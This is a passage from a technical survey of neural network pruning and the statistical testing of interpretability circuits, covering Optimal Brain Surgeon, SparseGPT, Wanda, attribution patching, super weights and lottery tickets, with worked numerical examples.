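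*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) extends the guarantee from the pruned network to the original by measuring how often the two disagree. If they give different answers on 2% of inputs, their accuracies can't differ by more than 2 points. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct answers, so an engineer can use unlabelled photographs. If the networks disagree on 2% of 10,000 photographs, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 1.2 points for sampling error, so the true drop in accuracy is at most 3.2 points. Unlike a compression bound, this limits the loss gap. It may overstate the gap considerably, because answers that pruning corrects count the same as answers it makes wrong.

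For language models, the difficulty is that the files are huge. Lotfi and colleagues addressed this by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bits per weight takes about 140 billion bits, while their dataset contains 1.2 trillion tokens. They obtained bounds better than guessing for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which they compressed by quantization rather than pruning. However, because tokens in a document aren't independent, the bounds cover only how well a model predicts freshly drawn next tokens in passages it saw in training, not how well it predicts new passages.

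Being able to remove half of a network's weights does not show that it has learned anything beyond its training examples. Zhou and colleagues trained 56-layer ResNets on small photographs, with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, but even when all the labels were random, half the weights could be removed with almost no loss of training accuracy. When more weights were removed, accuracy fell faster in the networks trained with more random labels.

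Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that researchers still dispute whether simplicity explains why large networks generalize. They estimate how much information a network takes from its training data without compressing the network. They train it on growing portions of the data, each time measuring how many bits it needs to encode the labels of the next portion. They then add up these bits and subtract the number that the final network needs for the same labels. On two sets of photographs, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalization error. The method doesn't use a mask, so it can't show which weights hold the information.

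### White's test for an irrelevant unit

In 1989, the econometrician Halbert White described a statistical test for whether a network needs a particular hidden unit (a neuron between the input and the output). The hypothesis is that the best possible network with the unit predicts no better than the best possible network without it. In this comparison, unlike in an ablation, the other weights can adjust to the unit's absence.

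The unit's contribution to the output is βψ(γ·x), where x is the input, γ is the list of the unit's input weights, ψ is its activation function and β is its output weight. If the unit is irrelevant, β is zero. The obvious test would be to estimate β and γ from the data and check whether β is further from zero than chance would explain.

A unit's input weights γ have no effect when β is zero. Units with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 5) then both contribute nothing, so no amount of data can determine which weights are correct. Standard significance tests assume that every parameter estimate settles on a single value as the data grow, and their thresholds are wrong when one doesn't. In this case, a search over γ will usually find input weights that happen to fit the noise, which makes an irrelevant unit look useful.

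White solved this by drawing γ at random, without looking at the data. The researcher trains the network without the unit, then tests whether the network's remaining errors correlate with the random unit's output. Only β is now unknown, so the standard chi-squared threshold applies again. Testing a mask on fresh data works for the same reason, since a choice made without the test data needs no correction for the search. The test is less sensitive, because a random unit may miss a pattern that a trained one would have found. Using several random units makes that less likely.

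White's test relies on theory that assumes the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. Many modern networks have more weights than training examples, so the test doesn't directly apply to them.

### Circuits against random circuits

Researchers who propose a circuit usually report how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour. This figure means little without a comparison, since a random set of parts of the same size might do as well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for proposed circuits and applied them to six published ones. Four were in trained transformers: the circuits for the names task and the years task in GPT-2 small, one for continuing a repeated sequence, and one for completing the documentation of a computer program. The other two were in artificial transformers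 compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance.

Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should be equally likely to do better on an example.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full network's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should do more harm than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

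| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated sequences | fail | pass | pass |
| Names | fail | fail | fail |
| Years | fail | fail | fail |
| Program documentation | fail | fail | unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the paper's main text describes the circuit as minimal, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections had a significant effect. None of the four circuits from trained transformers matched the full network. The circuit for the names came closest, but outperformed the full network on only 24% of examples.

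A pass on the first two tests is also weaker evidence than a fail. The researcher assumes that the circuit is ideal and looks for evidence against it, so a circuit can pass more easily when the dataset is small. The dataset for repeated sequences had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests would miss a real failure.

Two further tests reverse the burden of proof by requiring the circuit to outperform random ones. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the published circuit reproduced the network more closely than at least 90% of all such random circuits. To show this at 95% confidence, the published circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100. The circuits for the names and the years passed even against random circuits with 90% of the network's connections. The other two passed against random circuits with 30%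 of the connections.

The second test compares the harm from removing the circuit with the harm from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing each of the four circuits did more harm than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include parts of the published one, this was still true for all but the circuit for program documentation.

The four circuits are therefore far from random, but they aren't exact. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the years circuit and about a fifth from the names circuit with little effect on how well either circuit reproduced the network. They also found that removing either circuit could do more damage than removing the whole network. This happened when they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros, so the result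 also depends on the replacement value.

### Whether a new sample gives the same circuit

Shi and colleagues tested circuits that were already fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard instead tested whether the search would find the same circuit again with slightly different data. They used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They drew 100 new datasets of the same size from a dataset of prompts and repeated the search on each. They sampled with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times in a new dataset and others not at all.

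They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across three language models and three tasks, the index averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks.

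Part of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With the fast gradient-based approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect.

The search settings mattered even more. For the years task in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one combination produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a circuit depends on the method used to find it as well as on the model. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under the bootstrap is above 0.8.

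Some of this instability may come from searches that failed to find a working circuit. In the same Llama model, the circuits for the names had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. We would expect such poor circuits to have little in common. The results show that these search methods are unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that good circuits are unstable.

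Even good circuits can differ in structure and still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the circuits were for continuing a repeated sequence of words, but some prompts used common words and others rare ones. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, yet the connections found only with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

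To check that their analysis could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. After ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the models, the same analysis correctly found different circuits. In the main experiment, the analysis could still have missed differences of up to about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

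A low Jaccard index therefore counts against the claim that a circuit is the only one sufficient for a task, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that the circuit is sufficient. A researcher can test sufficiency on fresh prompts with the mask fixed. To test uniqueness, she has to repeat the search and test each circuit on the prompts that produced the others.

A researcher also has to test exactly the connections she names. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

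## Predicting the cost of removal in a trained network

An engineer could find the weight whose removal from a trained network increases the loss least by deleting each weight in turn and measuring the change in loss. For a language model with 7 billion weights, that would take 7 billion tests, and the results still wouldn't show how removing several weights together would change the loss. Pruning methods therefore predict these changes with importance scores, which they compute from the weights, gradients and activations of the intact network.

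### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

In the late 1980s, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived a score from the shape of the loss near the trained weights. If pruning changes the weights by δ, a Taylor series gives the change in the loss as

ΔL = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. A diagonal entry of H measures how sharply the loss curves as one weight changes, and the other entries measure how changing one weight alters the slope for another. Le Cun and colleagues then made three assumptions:

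- Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so g is zero and the first term vanishes.
- The loss is close to quadratic over the distance that the weights move, so the higher-order terms are negligible.
- The off-diagonal entries of H are negligible, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs.

Deleting weight i changes it by −wᵢ. With hᵢᵢ as its diagonal entry in H, the predicted cost is

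sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢwᵢ².

Magnitude pruning ranks weights in the same order as the curvature-based score if the curvature is equal for every weight. The assumption that the gradient is near zero applies only to a trained network, so SNIP, which scores weights before training, uses the gradient term instead.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the first two assumptions and dropped the third. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. It finds the δ that minimizes ½ δᵀHδ while setting weight q to zero. The solution, by Lagrange multipliers, is

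δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q, with cost L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and e_q is a list of zeros with a 1 in position q.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, (0.1, 1), and the Hessian of its loss has rows (100, 4) and (4, 0.2). Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that removing the first weight would raise the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 and removing the second would raise it by ½ × 0.2 × 1² = 0.1, so it removes the second.

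Optimal Brain Surgeon allows the first weight to change by an amount d when it deletes the second. The cost is then ½(100d² − 8d + 0.2), which is lowest at d = 0.04. The first weight grows from 0.1 to 0.14, and the cost falls to 0.02. If the method deletes the first weight instead, the best adjustment raises the second from 1 to 3, at a cost of 0.1.

| | First weight (0.1) | Second weight (1) |
|---|---|---|
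| Cost of deletion, other weight fixed (Optimal Brain Damage) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of deletion, other weight adjusted (Optimal Brain Surgeon) | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Deleting both weights increases the loss by ½(1 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 1.0. The Optimal Brain Damage scores add up to only 0.6 because they leave out the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, which contribute the other 0.4. Optimal Brain Surgeon gets the total right only if it recomputes its scores after each deletion. Once the second weight is gone, the first has a value of 0.14 and no other weight can be adjusted to compensate for its removal, so deleting it increases the loss by 0.98 instead of 0.1.

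The quadratic approximation is reliable only near the trained weights, but compensating for a small deletion may require a large change to other weights, as in the adjustment from 1 to 3. Hassibi and Stork reduce the resulting risk of error by adding a small constant to the diagonal of H, which penalizes large changes.

### How accurate the early predictions were

Le Cun and colleagues checked their predictions on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. They deleted parameters in order of score and compared the sum of the scores with the actual rise in the training loss. The two agreed well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the loss rose faster than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attribute this to the off-diagonal entries, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms, which matter more as larger weights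 are deleted.

With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in the loss on training or test data. That is about twice the number for which the score was accurate, because retraining repaired damage that the score didn't predict.

The scores also predict only the change in loss. Guided by the scores, Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from an earlier network with 10,000 parameters. The squared error grew tenfold on the training data and by 50% on new data, yet the network misclassified fewer of the new digits.

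Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they examined. In one test, they pruned a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining couldn't repair the mistake. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero. When they repeated the test from other starting weights, the two simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, while Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. However, a nine-weight network has little redundancy, so one wrong deletion does more harm than it would in a large network.

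### SparseGPT and Wanda

The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, avoid it by pruning one layer at a time and predicting the damage to that layer's output instead of to the loss. Suppose w is the row of weights that produces one output of the layer, and X holds the layer's inputs over a sample of text. Changing w by δ changes the output by δX, and the squared error is

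‖δX‖² = δ(XXᵀ)δᵀ.

This error is exactly quadratic, with XXᵀ serving as the Hessian, and it is at its minimum of zero before any weights are removed. The first two assumptions of Optimal Brain Damage therefore hold exactly for the layer. SparseGPT instead assumes that a small error in each layer's output raises the network's loss only slightly.

SparseGPT prunes each layer in four steps:

1. Run a sample of text through the network and record the layer's inputs, X.
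2. Compute XXᵀ and its inverse. One matrix serves every row, because all of the layer's outputs depend on the same inputs.
3. Take the columns of the weight table 128 at a time and mark the weights with the lowest Optimal Brain Surgeon cost for deletion.
4. Go through those columns from left to right, setting each marked weight to zero and adjusting the weights to its right in the same row. Then return to step 3 for the next 128 columns.

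The best adjustment for a removed weight would change all the remaining weights in its row, including those to its left. But each row loses different weights, so each would need its own matrix inverse. Adjusting only the weights to the right lets all rows share one sequence of inverses. Frantar and Alistarh could therefore prune OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in under 4.5 hours on one GPU. At 60% sparsity, its perplexity barely rose, while magnitude pruning began to reduce accuracy above 10% sparsity and ruined the model above 30%.

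Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed, omits both the inverse and the adjustment. The score of the weight from input j to output i is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over the sample. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row, so that every output loses the same share of its weights, and then recomputes the inputs to the next layer with the pruned weights in place. Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights within a row worked better than comparing them across a whole layer in language models, but not in image classifiers.

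Wanda is in effect Optimal Brain Damage applied to each layer's output, just as SparseGPT is Optimal Brain Surgeon applied to it. If the Hessian in the two-weight example were XXᵀ for a layer with two inputs, the inputs would have sizes of √100 = 10 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The Wanda scores would be 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 1 × 0.45 = 0.45, so Wanda would delete the second weight, as Optimal Brain Damage does. The squared scores, 1 and 0.2, are exactly twice the increases in loss that Optimal Brain Damage predicts.

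Including the inputs matters because large language models have a few activations about 100 times larger than the rest. Magnitude pruning deletes small weights attached to these inputs, even though those weights contribute a lot to the output. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks without retraining.

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 59.99% | 59.71% | 67.08% |
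| Magnitude, 50% | 46.94% | 51.14% | 60.93% |
| Wanda, 50% | 54.21% | 56.24% | 67.03% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 54.94% | 56.24% | 67.28% |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 48.53% | 48.75% | 64.14% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 50.60% | 50.94% | 63.89% |

Adjusting the remaining weights made almost no difference at 50% sparsity, but it improved the smaller models by about two points under the 2:4 pattern, which leaves less choice about which weights to delete. The good results for the 70-billion-parameter model are average accuracies on short tasks, so they could miss the losses in factual recall and long reasoning seen in other tests of pruned models.

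### Dependence on calibration data

The calibration data is the sample of text used to compute the scores. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences from C4, a collection of web pages, for both Wanda and SparseGPT. The scores are predictions about text like this sample. If the first input in the two-weight example were rarely active in the sample, so that its size was 1 instead of 10, its weight would score 0.1 and Wanda would delete it instead of the second weight. On text where the input has its usual size, the damage from that deletion would be 0.5 instead of 0.1.

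The choice of calibration data can also make a method look better than it is. *GRASPrune*, the method that Wang and colleagues used to remove half of LLaMA-2-7B, learns which parts to keep by training on 512 sequences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With 20% of the parameters removed, its perplexity on other WikiText-2 articles was 6.47, better than the 7.12 of the older method FLAP. But its perplexity was worse than FLAP's on C4 (11.44 against 10.71) and on a set of newspaper articles (48.2 against 36.9), probably because its selection of parts had adapted to Wikipedia.

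For a model that writes out its reasoning, the engineer must also decide which words to measure the loss on. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) compared using the words of the reasoning with using only the final answer. It tested four Qwen models, two of which DeepSeek had trained to reason. Mishra mean-ablated each attention head and scored it by how much the loss rose on 128 correctly solved GSM8K problems. He then pruned the lowest-scoring heads and tested the model on more than 500 new problems.

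Mishra scored heads on the reasoning and pruned the number that left about half the original accuracy. The table shows how many more percentage points the model lost when Mishra pruned the same number of heads but scored them on the answer instead.

| Model | Heads pruned | Further loss from scoring on the answer | 95% interval | Calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
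| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

The two smaller models had solved 63% and 74% of the problems before pruning, so the further loss left them with almost no correct answers. For the 7B models, both intervals include zero, so the results don't settle the question. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of calibration sample rather than the test problems. In DeepSeek's 7B model, scoring on the answer led to a loss of 22.8 points with one sample and a gain of 18.8 with another.

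Mishra's explanation is that the model usually states the answer in its reasoning before giving it formally. Repeating the answer is so easy that removing almost any head leaves the loss on it near zero, which makes the ranking of heads nearly arbitrary. In DeepSeek's 1.5B model, one head accounted for 97% of the total importance.

His control experiment suggests that this is only part of the reason. When he removed the reasoning from the text and scored heads on the answer alone, the answer was no longer easy to predict, but pruning went just as badly. DeepSeek's 1.5B model did 27.6 points worse than when heads were scored on the reasoning, and the other model did 35.9 points worse. The main benefit seems to come from scoring heads on the text that the pruned model will have to write.

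### What recent methods achieve

Several recent methods improve on Wanda and SparseGPT by pruning some layers more heavily than others. In *Automatic Pruning Discovery for Large Language Models*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to invent a new scoring formula, AutoPrune. They also proposed a rule that prunes a layer less if a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B at 60% sparsity, compared with about 5.5 before pruning.

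| Score | Same sparsity in every layer | Sparsity varied by layer |
|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 9.58 | 7.69 |
| Wanda | 9.71 | 8.89 |
| AutoPrune | 8.93 | 8.88 |

Varying the sparsity helped more than the new formula, and the best result came from combining varied sparsity with SparseGPT. The AutoPrune figures may also slightly overstate the method's performance, because Kang and colleagues chose among candidate formulas by pruning this same model to 50% and measuring its perplexity on WikiText-2, the dataset used in the table.

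In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) score weights using actual ablations. They switch off each attention head in turn, measure the rise in loss on a few hundred reasoning problems, and convert it to a factor between 1 and 10. They multiply each weight's magnitude by the factor for its head and delete the weights with the smallest products. MLP weights, which don't belong to a head, get the average factor of the heads in their layer.

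In Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 20% sparsity, this method scored 70.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with Wanda's 43.9%. On GSM8K, it scored 65.4% against Wanda's 72.1%. The GSM8K results look unreliable, because Wanda scored only 59.5% at 10% sparsity, and deleting more weights is unlikely to have improved its accuracy by 12.6 points. The ARC-Challenge difference is more convincing because it is larger. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well at 50% sparsity and attribute this to the rough scores for MLP weights.

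Methods that remove whole layers have to predict stronger interactions. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which layers 10 and 27 were the two that did the least harm when removed on their own, but removing layers 10 and 11 together did slightly less harm than removing 10 and 27 (a perplexity of 15.43 versus 15.45). Interactions seem to matter more as more layers are removed. The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2 under three ways of choosing which of its 32 layers to remove.

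| Method | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT: score every layer once | 16.7 | 36.4 | 82.0 | 158.0 |
| SLEB: remove one layer, then test the rest again | 14.2 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 58.1 |
| Ding and colleagues: learn from tests of many combinations | 14.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 38.1 |

Ding and colleagues measure the damage from removing a sample of layer combinations and train a small network to predict it for combinations they haven't tried. They then use the predictions to estimate each layer's Shapley value and remove the layers with the lowest values. When 12 layers were removed from Llama-3-8B, their method did worse than SLEB on WikiText-2, with a perplexity of 304.5 compared with 126.9, but better on two other datasets. ShortGPT measures importance differently from the other two methods, so interactions between layers may not fully explain why it does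 worse.

The share of parameters that can safely be removed using scores therefore depends on the model and the test. The 60% sparsity results come from LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 model, and even the best raised perplexity by 40%. Llama-3-8B kept most of its accuracy on reasoning tests at 10% to 20% sparsity. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, lost half its factual recall at about 43% when pruned with Kodathala and Vunnam's method. The scores have improved since 2023, but these results don't justify a general claim that half of a current language model can be removed without retraining.

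### Attribution patching

Interpretability researchers have a similar problem with activations. DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model has 250,880 MLP neurons, and activation patching would need a separate run for each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient calculation. Let M(a) be the network's result, such as the margin between two answers, when a part has activation a. If patching changes the activation by δ, the true effect and the estimate are

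true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a), estimate = g·δ,

where g is the gradient of M with respect to a. For zero ablation, δ is −a.

Attribution patching keeps the first-order term of the Taylor series and drops the second-order term, while Optimal Brain Damage does the reverse. Optimal Brain Damage can drop the first-order term because training brings the average loss close to a minimum with respect to the weights, where the gradient is near zero. Attribution patching uses the gradient of the margin on one prompt with respect to an activation. Training doesn't bring that margin close to a minimum, so the gradient is informative.

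The gradient estimate can fail badly when an attention head already attends almost entirely to one word. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the first word's score is 10 higher than the second's, so the first word gets 99.995% of the attention. If a patch makes the first word's score 10 lower than the second's, nearly all the attention moves to the second word, and the first word's share changes by about −1. But the gradient before the patch is only 0.000045 and the score difference changes by −20, so the estimated change is −20 × 0.000045, or about −0.0009. A researcher relying on this estimate would conclude that the patch has almost no effect.

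*AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two common causes of missed parts and corrects it by recalculating the attention exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. The other cause is cancellation, where a part raises the result through one route and lowers it through another. The two gradients nearly cancel, even if the full effects don't. To correct this, the paper blocks random routes during the gradient calculation so that the opposing effects don't cancel every time. It also recommends patching random groups of low-scoring parts to estimate how large any missed effects could be.

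*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the full network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the patched part alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the part's own curvature made it worse, with errors above 750%.

They instead add the second-order term for the whole network, ½ δᵀHδ, which they can compute without building the full Hessian. If this term is close to or larger than the original estimate in magnitude, the estimate may be badly wrong. In the attention head example, the term is about 10 times as large as the estimate. Adding it doesn't help much there, because it changes the estimate only from −0.0009 to −0.01.

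For large patches like this one, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. Five steps bring the estimate for the attention head to −0.86, much closer to the true value of −1. In Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Researchers can limit the extra computation by correcting only the parts whose ratio is high.

Backup heads, which Gong and colleagues studied, contribute only after other heads have been removed, so even an exact estimate of the effect of patching one part wouldn't reveal them. The effects of single neurons can also be too small to measure. In Mishra's tests, attribution patching's estimates for single neurons had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the effects of actual ablation. The median effect of a neuron was about a quarter of the measurement error, and rankings from two halves of the data had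 a correlation of 0.06. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation was 0.78.

Mishra argues that the effects of single neurons cancel. In all 50 groups, the effects of ablating each neuron individually added up to a reduction in loss, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. If each individual effect is smaller than the measurement error, however, a small bias shared by all the measurements could produce the same result. The finding is better evidence that single-neuron scores are unreliable than that the effects cancel.

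### Super weights

Pruning by a score that ranks nearly every weight correctly can still ruin a model if it removes one of the few weights whose importance the score misjudges. Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that some language models contain "super weights", single parameters whose removal makes the model far worse at predicting text. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models and confirmed the effect in all of them.

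| | Perplexity after removal | Accuracy on ARC-Easy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3,663 times higher | 60.7% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | about 4,400 times higher | 73.3% → 60.5% |

ARC-Easy is a set of science questions with four options each, so guessing gets about 25% right. OLMo-1B's accuracy fell close to that level after the removal. OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, because choosing an answer is easier than producing one.

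Super weights have large values, but a large value isn't enough to identify one. When Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by magnitude in five other models, zeroing them had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights don't occur in every model, but their test doesn't establish this, because a search by magnitude could have missed super weights in those five.

Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for unusually large activations during a single run of the model. Subramanian and colleagues repeated this search on 1,000 passages with OLMo-1B, and the same nine positions produced the largest activations every time. An engineer can therefore find candidates from a small sample of text before pruning. Wanda pruning should normally keep such a weight, since both its value and its input tend to be large. Removing whole neurons or layers is riskier, because it may also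 remove a super weight.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning only the most important weights could efficiently improve a model. When they trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%. They selected the largest weights by magnitude, so most were probably not super weights. The experiment still shows that the largest weights can be a poor choice for further training, even in a model where removing a few of them is disastrous.

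## Choosing which parameters to keep before training

An engineer who could choose before training which weights to keep would only need to train those. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket experiments suggest that a good choice often exists, but their method for finding it requires training the full network first, usually many times.

### The lottery ticket procedure

The usual version of the procedure builds the mask in rounds:

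1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough, then train what remains.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so 19 rounds leave 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, report that reaching that sparsity takes 3,058 epochs (passes through the training data) for ResNet-20. Training the full network once takes 160 epochs.

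In deeper networks, the procedure fails if step 4 resets the weights to their original random values. Researchers therefore train the network briefly before saving the copy, a change called rewinding. For ResNet-20, Arora and Teuscher saved the copy after 7.5 epochs. With rewinding, the experiment shows that a good sparse network exists early in training, but not that one exists at the start.

Either way, finding the mask takes a lot of computation because it requires a fully trained network. The mask could still save computation if it worked on other tasks. *Recent Advances on Neural Network Pruning at Initialization* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which winning tickets transferred between natural image datasets, and tickets from larger datasets transferred better. A transferred mask is a prediction, made before training on the new dataset, of which parameters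 to keep, based on a network already fully trained on other data.

### SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow

Several methods instead score the weights of an untrained network. In the table, g is the gradient of the loss, H is the Hessian, and r is a gradient that SynFlow computes without any data.

| Method | Score of weight i | Deletes | Training data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | absolute value of wᵢ | lowest scores | none |
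| SNIP | absolute value of gᵢwᵢ | lowest scores | a sample |
| GraSP | −wᵢ(Hg)ᵢ | highest scores | a sample |
| SynFlow | absolute value of rᵢwᵢ | lowest scores, in 100 steps | none |

SNIP estimates how much the loss would change, in either direction, if a weight were set to zero. It uses the first-order term that Optimal Brain Damage leaves out.

GraSP estimates how deleting each weight would affect learning speed. A small training step of size η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient, so a network with a larger gradient learns faster at first. Deleting weight i changes ‖g‖² by about −2wᵢ(Hg)ᵢ, where H is the Hessian of the loss. GraSP scores each weight by half this change, so deleting the weights with the highest scores should leave a network with a large gradient.

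SynFlow is meant to prevent layer collapse, in which pruning removes all of a layer's weights and disconnects the output from the input. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, sets every input to 1, and adds up the outputs to get a total R. Each weight's score is its absolute value times the gradient of R with respect to that value. In a simple network, each path from input to output contributes the product of its weights to R. A weight's score is then the part of R that comes from paths through that weight.

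Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The path through the first neuron has weights 2 and 0.1, and the path through the second has weights 0.5 and 0.5. Magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity deletes the 0.1 and one of the 0.5s, which breaks both paths. SynFlow scores both weights on the first path 0.2 and both on the second 0.25. It first deletes one weight from the first path. The other weight on that path then scores zero because it is no longer part of a complete path, so SynFlow deletes it next and leaves the second path intact.

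### How the scores compare with pruning after training

SNIP was published in 2019 and the other two methods in 2020. Their original papers included few comparisons with pruning after training. Frankle and colleagues made that comparison on four image classifiers. They pruned each network before training, trained the remaining parameters on the full schedule, and repeated every test with three or five random seeds. The table gives the highest sparsity at which each method kept full accuracy.

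| Network | Magnitude, after training | SNIP, before training | SynFlow, before training | Random, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.1% | 59% | 59% | 20% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.5% | 89.3% | 79% | 20% |
| ResNet-20 | 73.8% | no further than random | no further than random | – |
| ResNet-50 | 67.2% | no further than random | no further than random | – |

On VGG-16, SNIP needed 41% of the weights to keep full accuracy, about six times the 6.9% needed when pruning after training. On ResNet-18, it needed about three times as many weights as pruning after training. Frankle and colleagues suggest that ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 have less spare capacity for their tasks, since even pruning after training can remove fewer of their weights before accuracy drops.

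At sparsities where pruning before training lowers accuracy, the scores generally did better than random deletion, but none was best in every case. Magnitude pruning of the untrained network was the most accurate method on ResNet-20 and came within 0.4 percentage points of the best on VGG-16, which is surprising because the weights are random before training. SynFlow, which also uses no data, was competitive with SNIP, so SNIP gained little consistent advantage from using a sample of training data.

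### Layers rather than individual weights

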